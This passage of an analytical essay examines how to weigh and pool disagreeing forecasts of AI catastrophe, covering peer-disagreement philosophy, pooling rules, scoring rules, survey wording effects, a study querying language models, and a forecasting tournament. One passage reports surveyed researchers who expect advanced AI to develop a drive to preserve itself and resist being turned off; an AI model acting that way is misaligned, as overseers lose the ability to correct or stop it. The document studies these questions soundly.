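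If the restaurant bill was $179, each share comes to $42.96, so the bill supports $43 as strongly after the disagreement as before. On Kelly's view, the diner who calculated correctly has more reason to keep her answer than her friend has to keep his. The friend may feel just as sure, but Kelly replies that good and bad reasoning can feel the same without being equally good. This seems right about who is more rational, but it doesn't tell the diners what to pay. They can settle that with a calculator, whereas the two AI forecasters have no such check, and each is likely to think that the original evidence favours their own number.

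Kelly also argues that the equal weight view depends on uniqueness, since two people whose different credences are both rational seem to have no reason to change them. Christensen answers with a case in which two doctors have the same patient and data. One gives theory A 65% because it is simpler, and the other 35% because theory B fits the data better. The treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't prescribe it while admitting that her colleague's 35% is as well supported as her 65%. She has to believe that he weighed the evidence less well, or else move her credence towards his. An adviser who wants a costly halt to AI development because she puts catastrophe at 25% would face the same choice if she considered 0.1% equally well supported.

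Supporters of the equal weight view should also, by their own rule, become less confident in it because many philosophers reject it, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, the broader view that people should become much less confident when a peer disagrees has received largely negative attention since the early debate. But few of these difficulties give either diner a reason to ignore the other's answer, and they count mainly against a rule that always requires people to meet halfway.

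### Who counts as a peer on AI risk

People can usually trust experts who agree, but AI researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. The commentator Hanania asks what a non-expert should do in that case. An outsider might look for the best judges, but it may be unclear who they are. Definitions of a peer often combine familiarity with the evidence and freedom from bias, and a safety researcher may know the evidence better than a superforecaster but be more biased.

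Under Elga's definition, people don't have to add up these qualities. They only have to judge who would be more likely to be right in a disagreement. But they must make that judgment without relying on their reasoning about the disputed question. Otherwise, the concerned forecaster could dismiss anyone who said 0.1% on the grounds that 0.1% is wrong.

Elga thinks it is easy to assess someone's judgement independently of the disputed question in arithmetic, but hard in politics. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and doesn't consider her a peer. If Ann also sets aside these related questions, too little of her moral outlook remains for her to have any definite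 opinion of Beth's judgement.

The same thing can happen with AI. Even when the concerned forecaster sets aside her probability of catastrophe, she may still think the sceptic is wrong to distrust theoretical arguments or to expect gradual change. They could compare their records on short-range questions about AI, whose answers both can check, but they would have to decide whether accuracy over one year predicts accuracy over seventy-four. If AI is about to break with the past, expecting little change will have made the sceptic's forecasts accurate until now but will make them wrong when it matters most. So their disagreement about AI affects how each interprets the other's record.

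Critics could complain that this lets people listen only to those who agree with them. Elga replies that everyone should consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that people who share much of their outlook should move their views a long way towards each other. The two forecasters may share that much. They gave similar answers to the wider question about the next thousand years, so their outlooks are probably closer than Ann's and Beth's.

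Giving even a little weight to a much higher estimate can greatly raise a very low credence. Suppose the concerned forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the sceptic's number is the one to trust, and the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that hers is. If they average the two numbers with these weights, she moves from 25% to 17.5%, while he moves from 0.1% to 2.6%, which is 26 times his original estimate. To stay below 1%, he would have to give her estimate a weight of less than 4%.

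### Three ways to combine 25% and 0.1%

Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one by a formula. Three common pooling rules give very different results for the two forecasters, although each rule's result would stay the same if the forecasters swapped numbers. Easwaran and colleagues regard this symmetry as the core of the equal weight view. If they are right, the view is compatible with all three results.

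**The plain average** is (25% + 0.1%) / 2 = 12.6%. It suits someone who thinks one forecaster has the right number and either is equally likely to be that one. The average is equally far from both forecasts in percentage points, but she moves by only 1.2 bits and he moves by 7.2. The result also hardly depends on how small the smaller number is. If the sceptic had said 0.0001%, the average would only fall to 12.5%.

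Averaging in stages can give a different answer from averaging all at once. Suppose the concerned forecaster also meets a colleague who says 5%. If she averages with the sceptic first and the colleague second, she ends at 8.8%. In the opposite order she ends at 7.6%, and averaging all three numbers at once gives 10%. To avoid this, she would have to remember how many people had already influenced her credence.

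**The geometric mean of the odds** is the square root of their product:

√(1/3 × 1/999) = 1/54.7, or 1.8%.

This is the midpoint in bits, so each forecaster moves by 4.2. The rule suits people who have the same evidence but may each have misjudged its strength, with errors in bits equally likely in either direction. Similarly, in Kelly's example of two equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees, 70 would be a sensible estimate. Differences between very small probabilities can change the result a lot. If the sceptic had said 0.0001%, the result would have been 0.06%, so he would need to know whether he meant one in a thousand or one in a million.

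**Multiplying the odds** is the rule that Easwaran and colleagues propose:

1/3 × 1/999 = 1/2,997, or 0.03%.

The result is lower than either forecaster's credence because the rule treats any credence below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe. When the sceptic hears 25%, he therefore becomes less worried. The rule assumes that the forecasters have independent evidence, and that the chance of each reporting a credence of q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false. A person is then nine times more likely to report 90% if the claim is true than if it is false. A person is also 999 times more likely to report 0.1% if the claim is false than if it is true, which is a strong assumption about anyone's forecasts of human extinction.

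Easwaran and his co-authors use the word synergy for cases where the combined credence falls outside the range of the original credences, and they argue that such results are sometimes right. In an example they take from Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure of a drug dose and asks a colleague to work it out independently. The colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the second opinion supports the first. Multiplying the odds would raise it to 99.9%.

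Two people who know that a die is fair both give a six a probability of 1/6. If they multiply their odds, they get a probability of 1/26, which is too low, because neither has any evidence against a six. The break-even point, at which another person's probability leaves yours unchanged, should have been 1/6. Easwaran and colleagues let people change this point by dividing the product of the odds by the odds of the new break-even point. For the two forecasters, a break-even point of 1% gives a pooled credence of 3.2%, and one of 0.01% gives 77%. They would get the same results by starting from a shared prior equal to the break-even point. Anyone who uses this rule therefore has to settle the question about priors that the forecasters couldn't.

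*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a case, first identified by Dietrich in 2010, in which multiplying two people's probabilities for objective chances effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Suppose two people have no idea how a coin is biased, and each sees three heads in four separate tosses. If they multiply the probabilities they give to each possible bias, they reach the same opinion as someone who saw all eight tosses, and give the next toss a 70% probability of heads. If they multiply only their odds for the next toss, they get 80%, because, as in Aumann's coin example, those odds alone don't show how much each person has seen. The paper also argues that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts. Using it with AI forecasters would be risky because they have probably read many of the same reports.

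### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose two forecasters agree that a new report about AI has a Bayes factor of 10. They could pool their credences and then update the result, or each could update before they pool. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both procedures always give the same answer when everyone agrees on the weight of the evidence.

| Rule | Before the report | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
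|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 12.6% | 59% | 39% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 15% | 15% |
| Multiplying the odds | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

The average fails this test because the two forecasters did not find the report equally surprising. The concerned forecaster thought a catastrophe more likely, so she gave the report 3.2 times the probability that the other forecaster did. Someone unsure which forecaster to trust would therefore count the report in her favor and raise the weight on her opinion from 50% to 76%. Averaging the two forecasts before updating has the same effect. If the forecasters instead update first, to 77% and 1%, and then take a plain average, each still has a weight of 50%.

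A person who is unsure which of the two to trust should therefore prefer 59%. But a committee that averages its members' numbers out of habit has no such reason to prefer it, and its chair could shift the result 20 percentage points by choosing whether members vote before or after reading the report.

Multiplying the odds fails for a different reason. If both forecasters update before they multiply, they count the report twice, and a group of ten would count it ten times. Easwaran and colleagues show that the order of updating and multiplying makes no difference if only one person updates on the report.

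Geometric pooling passes the test. If both forecasters multiply their odds by 10, the pooled odds, which are the square root of the product of their odds, also grow by a factor of 10. But the pooled probability of catastrophe depends on how the forecasters divide up the possibilities. With three or more outcomes, they take the geometric mean of their probabilities for each one and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the concerned forecaster divides her 25% into 20% for a sudden catastrophe and 5% for a gradual one, and the sceptic divides his 0.1% into 0.02% and 0.08%. If they pool over sudden catastrophe, gradual catastrophe and no catastrophe, the total for catastrophe is 1.4%, compared with 1.8% when they treat catastrophe as a single outcome. The plain average gives 12.6% both times.

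A single zero also determines the result of geometric pooling. If nine people say 25% and one says 0%, the pooled probability is 0%, whereas the average is 22.5%. Some researchers surveyed about AI do say 0%, so anyone who pools their answers geometrically must first decide what to do with the zeros.

Averaging has a different weakness when an argument has several premises. Suppose two people agree that two premises are unrelated. One gives each premise 90% and the other gives each 10%, so their probabilities that both are true are 81% and 1%, which average to 41%. If they first average their credences in each premise, they get 50% for each and 25% for both. If the group uses 41% and then learns that the first premise is true, it has to raise its probability for the second from 50% to 82%, although both members consider the first irrelevant to the second. Easwaran et al. describe the same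 problem with two coins. Geometric pooling avoids this problem here if the two people pool over all four combinations of true and false premises.

Mathematicians have proved that no pooling rule can have certain combinations of desirable properties. The choice of rule should therefore depend on why people disagree. The average makes sense if one person is right and nobody knows which, the geometric mean if both have misjudged the same evidence, and multiplication if they have seen different evidence. The two forecasters probably differ for more than one of these reasons, so none of the three results is clearly the correct probability of catastrophe.

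### When many people agree

Elga accepts that a person's own view should count for very little if 99 peers have independently reached a different one. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority can be. If 99 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 98 of them repeat the first person's answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

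Given the first opinion, a second adds evidence only if its probability depends on whether a catastrophe is coming. Suppose one researcher says 10% and another copies her. The second answer was certain to be 10% whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so its Bayes factor is 1. Most real cases are less extreme, since people who read the same reports still think about them differently.

In an unusually large example, a November 2026 study, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, word for word. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk queried each model five times at each reasoning setting it offered, without web access. The study took 3,330 queries and cost about $35.

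At the models' default settings, their median probability was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the human researchers'. Estimates varied even less among the newer half of the models than among the older half. In total, 88% of the models' answers listed loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

Someone who treated these answers as 241 independent measurements could claim to know the average to within about 0.6 percentage points. Multiplying the models' odds would be far worse. If every model gave a probability of 10%, and the break-even point stayed at 50%, the combined odds would be about 1 to 10²³⁰.

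Kauk warns that the answers "are not independent judgments". They probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys of experts, and developers' choices about how to train the models to behave. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters appear in 18% of the explanations. The answers need not all come from one published figure. AI Impacts published its newer survey median, also 10%, only in September 2026, and half of the models were already available by early March. But other estimates of about 10%, such as the low end of Hinton's range, had been public for longer.

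Shared sources can make a large number of opinions worth very few. Suppose n people or models estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same spread, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, 241 models are worth about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two, and adding thousands more would hardly help. Nobody knows the correlation for AI catastrophe, because measuring the models' errors would require knowing the right answer. The models' close agreement can't reveal it either, since they would agree closely if they were all accurate and also if they all shared the same mistake.

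Two of Kauk's findings don't look like simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2% at the expensive end. Models that reasoned for longer kept roughly the same estimate but gave a higher upper limit. Kauk considers whether more capable models have better information about what AI systems can do, but says the results don't show this. Newer models may give similar estimates just because they share more training data or because developers trained them in similar ways.

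The models could all have learned from the same human estimates and still be right, if those estimates were well founded. But their agreement would then be further evidence for 10% only to the extent that the models added something beyond those estimates. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and checking whether their answers stay the same. If these models still answered near 10%, copying could not explain the agreement, although the models might still share other sources and mistakes.

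## What a stated probability of catastrophe measures

The rules for pooling 25% and 0.1% depend on each number being the forecaster's real credence and on both referring to the same event. Neither is generally a safe assumption for AI catastrophe. People have little reason to forecast carefully when nobody will check the result in their lifetime, and surveys that seem to cover the same event often define it differently. The wording of a question can also change the answer.

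### How scoring rules reward honesty

The simplest way to learn someone's credence is to ask. A more careful way is to offer them two tickets. One pays $100 if a testing group reports next year that an AI system has copied itself onto other machines. The other pays $100 if they draw a red ball from an urn in which 35 of the 100 balls are red. If they would be equally happy with either ticket, their credence is 35%. This takes time, so people who run large forecasting projects usually ask for a number and later judge it with a scoring rule, a formula that computes a score from the forecast and the outcome.

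A good scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. One example is the Brier score, which squares the error in a forecast. The concerned forecaster gives the report of a self-copying system a 35% chance, so she can calculate the score to expect from an honest forecast and from two dishonest ones.

| Her forecast | Score if the report appears | Score if it doesn't | Score she expects |
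|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

For any forecast r, she expects a score of (r − 0.35)² + 0.2275, which is lowest when r is 0.35. If the organiser used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, she would expect a score of 0.35 + 0.3r and would do best by forecasting 0%. The accuracy argument for coherence relies on the score being strictly proper, which is true of the Brier score but not of the plain distance.

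Suppose the organiser pays each forecaster $100 minus $100 times the score. The concerned forecaster expects $77.25 if she is honest and $71 if she says 10% or 60%. Someone who dislikes risk might still move her forecast towards 50%, because a forecast of 50% earns $75 whatever happens.

### When nobody will be there to collect

Now suppose the organiser uses the same payments for a catastrophe by 2100 that would kill everyone. If it happens, nobody can pay or collect, so only the payment for a safe outcome matters, and every forecaster earns the most by saying 0%, whatever they believe. The concerned forecaster would get $93.75 for an honest 25% and $100 for saying 0%. The sceptical one would get a hundredth of a cent less for an honest 0.1% than for saying 0%.

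The delay is a problem even if people survive. At 3% interest, $100 payable in 74 years is worth about $11 today, and most of today's forecasters won't live to collect it.

The two forecasters could make a bet in which the sceptic pays first. He gives her $100 now, and she repays him with something extra in 2100 if there has been no catastrophe. Ignoring interest, she would agree to repay up to $133, because she sees only a 75% chance of having to, and he would accept anything over $100.10. Over 74 years, the difference between those sums amounts to only 0.4 percentage points of interest a year. The terms would depend less on their disagreement about AI than on how much each of them wants money now, or whether he trusts her heirs to pay.

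It is hard to reward accuracy in very small probabilities, even when someone can check the outcome. If an event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.998 for a forecaster who said one in a thousand and 0.999998 for one who said one in a million. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It separates the two forecasters better, with penalties of about 10 and 20 bits. But because such events are so rare, it would take thousands of similar questions to find out which forecaster was closer.

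### Forecasting what a panel will say

Researchers can get a result sooner by asking people to predict what a panel of experts will later think. For example, they could pay forecasters in 2030 according to how close their predictions were to the panel's median probability of catastrophe that year.

This restores the reason to be honest, but only about what forecasters expect the panel to say. If the sceptic expects the median panellist to say 5%, he should forecast 5%, even though he still believes the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. If the concerned forecaster also expects a median of 5%, their forecasts will be identical, while their beliefs about whether a catastrophe is coming will still be 8.4 bits apart.

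One defence of the method is that a panel is more trustworthy than any of its members, and that its members will know more in 2030 than anyone does now. If someone plans to adopt the panel's view when she hears it, her credence now must equal the credence she expects the panel to have, on average, for the same reason that it must equal her own expected future credence. Her forecast of the panel's opinion is then also a forecast of the event, which isn't true for someone who expects the panel to be wrong.

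The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report on a regular survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers pointed out the mistake, it changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

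Panellists with very different beliefs about AI can all forecast a share of 23% of the panel. The institute scored this question by squared error, so a panellist does best by forecasting the average share she expects. The table shows three imaginary panellists who should all forecast 23%.

| Her credence in rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Her forecast |
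|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

In the first row, 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. This panellist thinks rapid progress is very unlikely, but she expects a fifth of her colleagues to see it even if it doesn't occur. At least one real respondent later said he had misread the question, so the published average may mix forecasts about the panel with forecasts about AI. The correction affected only one of the report's 18 questions, but that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

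### How AI Impacts worded its questions

People who survey AI researchers mostly ask them for probabilities directly and have no way of checking the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI venues. To test the effect of wording, AI Impacts gave random groups different versions of its question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

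| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The event in the second row is one form of the event in the first, so it can't coherently be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted herself, but random groups of this size should hold similar views. Naming a cause probably made the event easier to imagine.

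All respondents also received a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed that someone builds it and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The extremely bad outcome, with human extinction as the example, got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, compared with a mean of 16.2% for the first version of the extinction question. One would expect this outcome to get the higher mean, since extinction is only one example of it and AI is presumably more dangerous if HLMI exists. Respondents may have given lower answers because they had to leave room for four other outcomes.

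AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods treats the similar medians from all four versions of the question as evidence that the result is robust. This is reasonable evidence that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% risk, but individual answers varied far more than the medians did. Kauk notes that answers to the first version alone ranged from 0% to 100%. A minority of very high answers raised the mean to more than three times the median. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 5% median as the mean, which makes the average estimate look much lower than it was.

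Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the chance of HLMI within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. It asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both versions measure how the probability of HLMI rises over time, so a person with coherent beliefs would give matching answers. But respondents asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those asked for years put it 17 years away.

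An even larger gap appeared when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so Grace and colleagues expected similar dates and can't fully explain the 69-year difference. But only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question first had them think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

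A forecaster's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 may depend heavily on when she expects such AI, so these effects could change that estimate too. An expected arrival in 2047 leaves 53 years for a disaster before the deadline, while one in 2116 falls after it.

### What changed in the later survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next round of the survey, from December 2024. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%.

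The doubling exaggerates how much opinion moved. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in answers near the middle of the distribution can move the median from 5% to 10%.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations remained, with researchers now giving a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation of occupations by 2098. Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues where AI Impacts got its list.

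Who answers can matter more than the exact wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The paper attributes the difference from the researchers' 16.2% partly to the audience having chosen to attend. It also lists as factors the changes to the question, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and two more years of AI progress. Among AI researchers, selection could instead lower the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

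Some critics think that asking researchers for a probability of extinction creates the concern it is meant to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that the question promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. Portfolio describes a study that let more than 4,000 AI researchers write in their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't conflict with the stated probabilities, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something she thinks is certain, such as fake videos.

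### Agreement without a number

Other surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement, and their answers can't be turned into probabilities. In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of 327 language researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Playtech's Romanian news article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, about 30% of whom thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. One respondent might call a 5% risk "very plausible", while another might use the phrase only for risks above 50%.

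To learn why experts disagree, Field also asked his respondents to rate nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". He found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone with a credence of 5% in catastrophe has reason to be concerned and can still think that Yampolskiy's 99.99% is an overstatement.

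The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can always turn off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 2.9 among academics and 1.3 among safety researchers. If two people mean such different things by "advanced AI", their probabilities of catastrophe may partly be about different technologies. But they also disagree about which of these technologies companies will build, and a better definition won't settle that disagreement.

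The link Field found between scepticism and unfamiliarity with safety research is fairly weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity statistically account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their views changed slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance.

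### How bad and how soon

The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for 2100, 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, come from a survey of its panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, which includes a disaster from which humanity recovers but excludes a permanent loss of human control in which most people survive. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and the median expert gives a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 and 1% by 2050. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in 2030, and the median expert gives a 1% chance by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

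The 2026 MIT study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has a much lower threshold. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The Australian trade publication IDM reports that civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted. The study used the Delphi method. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revised their ratings. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. IDM reports that with cost-effective safety measures, five stayed above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

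| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or a similar loss of power | None | None | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress | Median 2% or 10% |
| The same experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | Median 62% |
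| Experts in the MIT study | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Business as usual | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| The concerned and the sceptical forecaster | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | None | 25% and 0.1% |

A headline could report three of these rows as "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe", even though the events differ greatly in size. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, and the institute's threshold requires roughly 800 times as many. A loss of $100 billion could occur without any deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute cites nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, from attacks with or without AI, and five such years would exceed $100 billion.

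The MIT figures and the institute's forecasts for 2030 have the same deadline, but they come from different groups of experts and different methods, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference between over 10% and at most 1%. The institute's two questions about 2050 are easier to compare because the same panel answered both. The panel's median forecast was 62% for an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and between 1% and 5% for one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. In odds, these forecasts differ by 5 to 7.3 bits, so the same panel can seem optimistic or pessimistic depending on which one someone quotes.

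Conditions make a smaller difference. Moving from slow to rapid progress raises the median for 2100 from 2% to 10%, or by 2.4 bits. To combine the two figures, a reader needs a probability of rapid progress, but the 23% from the 2025 report is a forecast of the panel's votes. The credence in rapid progress behind that forecast could be 5%, 23% or 40%. If the reader counts everything short of rapid progress as slow, these credences give totals of 2.4%, 3.8% and 5.2% respectively.

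People can also read the same condition differently. The slow scenario in the 2025 report included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a working day, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic put the chance of that much progress by the end of 2030 below 0.1%, while others told the institute that it had already happened. People who disagree this much could state the same risk "if progress is slow" while imagining very different machines.

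### Percentages and "1 in X"

Surveys usually ask for a percentage, which is a poor scale for very rare events. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1%, the smallest whole number above zero, even though it means one chance in a hundred. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the probabilities of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning.

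The second answer is 750,000 times smaller, a difference of 19.6 bits. This is more than twice the gap between the concerned and the sceptical forecaster, even though the event and the deadline were the same in both formats. Either at least one of the formats badly misrepresents what people believe, or people have no definite belief about the event.

The experiment doesn't show which format is better. The "1 in X" version also supplied examples, and someone who has just read about lightning strikes may pick a number of similar size without thinking much about extinction. The percentage version may have drawn people towards familiar small numbers such as 5%. The result also doesn't imply that experienced forecasters would shift as far. The sceptic's 0.1% shows that he, at least, was willing to go below 1%.

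### What remains after the wording

The differences in the table below are between group medians, so they can't be added together or subtracted from anyone's personal estimate, but they do give a sense of scale.

| What changes | Answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Naming loss of control as the cause of extinction | 5% and 10% | 1.1 bits |
| Assuming slow or rapid AI progress | 2% and 10% | 2.4 bits |
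| Lowering the threshold from a tenth of humanity to 50 deaths or $100 billion | 1% to 5%, and 62% | 5 to 7.3 bits |
| Answering "1 in X", with examples, instead of a percentage | 5% and 1 in 15 million | 19.6 bits |
| Asking the sceptical or the concerned forecaster | 0.1% and 25% | 8.4 bits |

The second and third rows aren't mistakes, because different questions should get different answers. They can explain most of the contrast between one survey's headline and another's, but not the large disagreement among people answering the same question. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers to one version ran from 0% to 70%. A researcher who answers 5%, the median, and one who answers 70% differ by 5.5 bits, about five times the effect of naming loss of control as the cause.

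Some of that spread could still be hidden disagreement about meaning, since the question had no deadline and left "disempowerment" open to interpretation. But experts also disagree when the event is precisely defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous maths problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more, and another quarter gave about 30% or less. The two groups were at least 3.3 bits apart, even though mathematicians can settle the question by checking a proof.

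The two forecasters' disagreement can't be only about the speed of progress either. If both accepted that the risk of existential catastrophe is 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and put the risk with moderate progress somewhere between, coherence would keep each one's overall probability between 2% and 10%. Hers is above that range and his is below it, so they must also disagree about how dangerous AI would be at a given speed.

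Interviews suggest similar disagreements about the world. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees mostly agreed that AI systems would gradually become able to develop AI by themselves, but disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

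The "1 in X" result is harder to dismiss. That format might lower both forecasters' answers by about the same number of bits and leave the gap between them unchanged, or it might affect one much more than the other. The institute could find out by asking the same people in both formats, some time apart, and then showing them any mismatch. Someone who says 0.1% one month and 1 in 15 million the next would have to decide which she meant. If she couldn't, part of the 8.4 bits would be a difference between numbers that neither person firmly believes.

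## What happened when forecasters who disagreed compared reasons

The two credences in the running example, 25% and 0.1%, come from people who then spent eight weeks explaining their reasons to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute brought them together because experts and superforecasters were still far apart at the end of an earlier, larger tournament.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people, about half from each group, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The design gave them an incentive both to forecast accurately and to write explanations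 that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The arguments changed few minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. In log-odds, the medians were 3.0 bits apart on extinction and 2.6 bits apart on catastrophe. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but those gaps were much smaller. The two groups often agreed, however, about what AI would do in the next few years.

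Critics suggested that the participants hadn't really engaged with each other. Discussion in some teams had dwindled, and the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. One participant admitted he had forgotten that intelligent people still regarded recent AI advances as hype, and had no explanation ready to give them. If these critics were right, more time and better advocates should have brought the groups closer to agreement.

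### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and try to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all put the probability of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The institute found the eleven concerned participants mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and expected each to put the probability above 10%. It chose people because they disagreed, so the distance between the groups doesn't show how far apart typical researchers are.

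The question they disagreed about defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that most people survived would not have counted.

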